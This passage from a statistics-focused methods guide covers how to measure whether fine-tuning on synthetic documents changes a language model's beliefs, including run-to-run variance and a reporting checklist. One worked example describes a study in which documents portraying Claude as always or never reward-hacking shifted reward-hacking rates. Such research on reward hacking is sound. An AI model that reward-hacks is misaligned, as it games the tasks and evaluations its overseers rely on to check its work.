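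$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{trained on A}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{trained on B}) = 85 - 12 = 73$$

Both copies started from the same prior $p$. If training on A raised belief in A by $a$ points and training on B lowered it by $b$, then

$$(p + a) - (p - b) = a + b$$

and the prior cancels, whatever it was. So does any push that the two sets of documents share. The match is also closer than with a sham corpus, because both sets have the same number of sentences reporting a result. Neither a prior belief nor a change in style could produce a difference of 73 points, so the model's answers must depend on what the documents state.

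The 73-point difference includes the effect of the documents about B as well as what the model learned from A. With a prior of 40%, it is the sum of a 45-point rise from A and a 28-point fall from B. With a prior of 80%, it would be the sum of a 5-point rise and a 68-point fall, so almost all of it would come from B. Separating the two effects requires a third model. The sham-trained model, at 52%, gives 85 − 52 = 33 points from A and 52 − 12 = 40 points from B. Halving 73 gives 36.5, which is close to 33 here only because the two effects were similar in size.

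A rival answer works better if the model finds it about as plausible as the original, since a surprising claim may need more training and affect more of the model's other answers. The team should also measure belief in B directly, because a copy that gives the A results 12% of the time could be giving the B results the other 88% of the time or hedging in half of its answers.

A few studies use two opposed corpora and a neutral one, so the effect of each opposed corpus can be measured separately. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on texts that strengthened or weakened the evidence about which sentence pattern certain verbs take. Their preference score, a double difference, changed by +0.73 after the strengthening texts, −0.43 after the weakening texts and +0.03 after control texts. Compared with the control texts, the strengthening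 texts raised the score by 0.70 and the weakening texts lowered it by 0.46, for a total gap of 1.16.

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) used the design to study behaviour in preliminary work at Anthropic, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated one set of documents describing Claude as a model that always reward-hacks when it can, and another describing it as one that never does. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking. Both are full of the same technical vocabulary, which controls for the effect of just reading about the subject. The table gives the share of responses that met the criteria for reward hacking on a set of model-written tasks.

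| Model | Original | After "always" documents | After "never" documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 5.6 points |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% | 4.3 points |

In the XL model, the largest of a series, 4.4 of the 5.6 points come from the rise and 1.2 from the fall. The original rate was already near zero, so it had little room to fall, but the rise is also larger in log-odds, 0.71 compared with 0.31. Two smaller models didn't fit the pattern, because the "always" documents didn't increase reward hacking in one and the "never" documents didn't reduce it in the other.

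The "always" set had 149.9 million tokens and the "never" set 92.3 million, because Hu and colleagues had added facts to the first to strengthen the link between seeking reward and hacking. To check whether the difference in size mattered, they tested the models during training and found that most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 64 steps, or about 59 million tokens. That is less than one pass through even the smaller set, so the extra volume probably made little difference. The check can't rule out an effect of the extra content, because only four facts in each set mirror each other. Three facts in the "always" set have no counterpart, and some of the 5.6 points may come from them.

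Hu and colleagues also measured how often the models reasoned explicitly about maximising reward. In the XL model, this rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the "always" documents, but it also rose to 2.2% after training on the "never" documents. They suspect the second rise occurred because some of the "never" documents state that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The difference between the two trained models is 5.1 points, less than the before-after gain of 6.8, because it excludes the increase that both sets of documents produced.

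The same can happen with documents that correct a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Other copies of the models were trained on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. The rate after the false posts was therefore 33 percentage points higher than after the corrected posts and 39 points higher than after the neutral text. The two-answer difference between the corrected posts and the neutral text is too small to establish that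 the corrected posts encouraged the claim, but it wouldn't be surprising if they did, because they were still about arson.

### Facts and training runs are the units of replication

If the team samples 100 answers to a question about each of its 40 targets, it has 4,000 answers but still only 40 facts and one trained model. Treating the answers as 4,000 independent observations is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using the level at which a study sets its experimental conditions independently as the unit of analysis. When a team compares a trained model with a sham-trained one, the condition applies to a whole training run, so the run is the unit. When it randomly chooses which facts to train, the unit is the fact.

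A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives a sense of the size of the error. If each question gets $n$ answers, and answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

$$1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

With 100 answers to each of 10 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 50.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that counting repeated draws as separate units only makes the interval narrower. This mistake is hard to notice because it doesn't affect the estimate.

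For the gain over sham, the main sources of error add up roughly as

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{fact}}^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{F R K}$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $R$ the number of pairs of trained and sham runs, and $K$ the number of answers per fact from each model. Suppose the gain varies with a standard deviation of 20 points across facts and 4 points across pairs of runs. Sampling one answer from each model adds a standard deviation of about 60 points, which is right for belief rates of 85% and 52%.

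A team with 10 facts, one pair of runs and 1,000 answers per fact has a standard error of 7.5 points. If it counted only the sampling error, it would report 0.6 points. A team with 40 facts, three pairs of runs and 25 answers per fact has a standard error of 4.1 points, with less than a third as many answers. After the first few dozen answers per fact, it is better to add facts and runs than more answers.

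A team interested only in the Orsholm vote can drop the first term, since it isn't generalising to other facts, but it should then treat the wordings of the question as a sample. If the team cares about one trained model and not the method, random assignment of facts within that run can be enough. Lesci and colleagues similarly note that averaging over many runs measures what a type of model tends to memorise, which may not be what a specific model memorised.

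How much results vary between runs depends on the measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning a small Llama model several times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers had tested, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. But the share of the model's reasoning in Greek was the same in all three runs. A team therefore can't rely on an estimate of run-to-run noise from another paper or from a different measure in its own.

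Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve this. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) fixes the settings and resets the seed before every run, and concludes that a difference between two models can be attributed to their training texts. Nothing else differed, but different texts send the two runs along different paths, and another seed might have produced a different gap. Testing one run at many checkpoints doesn't help either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats these as repeated measurements of a single run. With only one seed per condition, there may be no way to measure the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) first estimated it from the spread of the effects under study, and the result was several times larger than the error that repeated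 runs later implied.

In the bushfire study, the 15 assertions of arson arrests came from three training runs, with 5, 2 and 8 out of 12. The standard error of the 42% rate would be 8 points if the 36 answers were independent, but it is 14 points when calculated from the three runs. Three runs give such a poor estimate of the noise that a conventional 95% interval would stretch from below zero to above 100%. The better evidence is that all three runs scored above each of the three control runs, none of which had more than 1 out of 12. If the false posts had made no difference, the three runs trained on them would have the three highest scores out of six one time in twenty.

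*Training language models on first-person reactions* reports a gain of 14.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, with an interval from 10.5 to 18.5 when the researchers resampled only the questionnaire items. When they also resampled the adapters, the interval ran from 6.7 to 24.6, more than twice as wide. This model had one adapter for each of the six beliefs, so the wider interval reflects differences between beliefs more than differences between seeds. A regression with separate random effects for items and runs also accounts for both sources of variation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this kind of regression for studies that question a model in many independent sessions, and a fine-tuning study could use training runs in place of sessions.

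### A minimum reporting list

A study that claims to have taught a model a new fact should report at least the following:

- The target and bystander questions in full, how the researchers chose them, and whether chance decided which facts went into the training data.
- The prior on each item, with the wordings, sampling settings and number of answers behind it.
- The scores before and after training for every group of items in every model, so that readers can calculate the other estimates or change the scale.
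- The share of hedged, refused and ambiguous answers before and after, and how the scoring treats them.
- What the sham or rival documents have in common with the real ones, including their length, total tokens and number of training steps.
- The before-after gain along with at least one estimate that uses a comparison model or bystanders, and which estimate the researchers chose as the main one before seeing the results.
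- The main estimate in log-odds as well as percentage points, if the priors of targets and bystanders differ by more than a few points.
- The numbers of facts, wordings, training runs and answers, given separately, with an interval that reflects variation across facts and runs.
- The result of every training run, including runs that the analysis leaves out and the rule for leaving them out. Hunter and colleagues, for example, excluded 24 of 240 runs because training had not moved the intended trait far enough.
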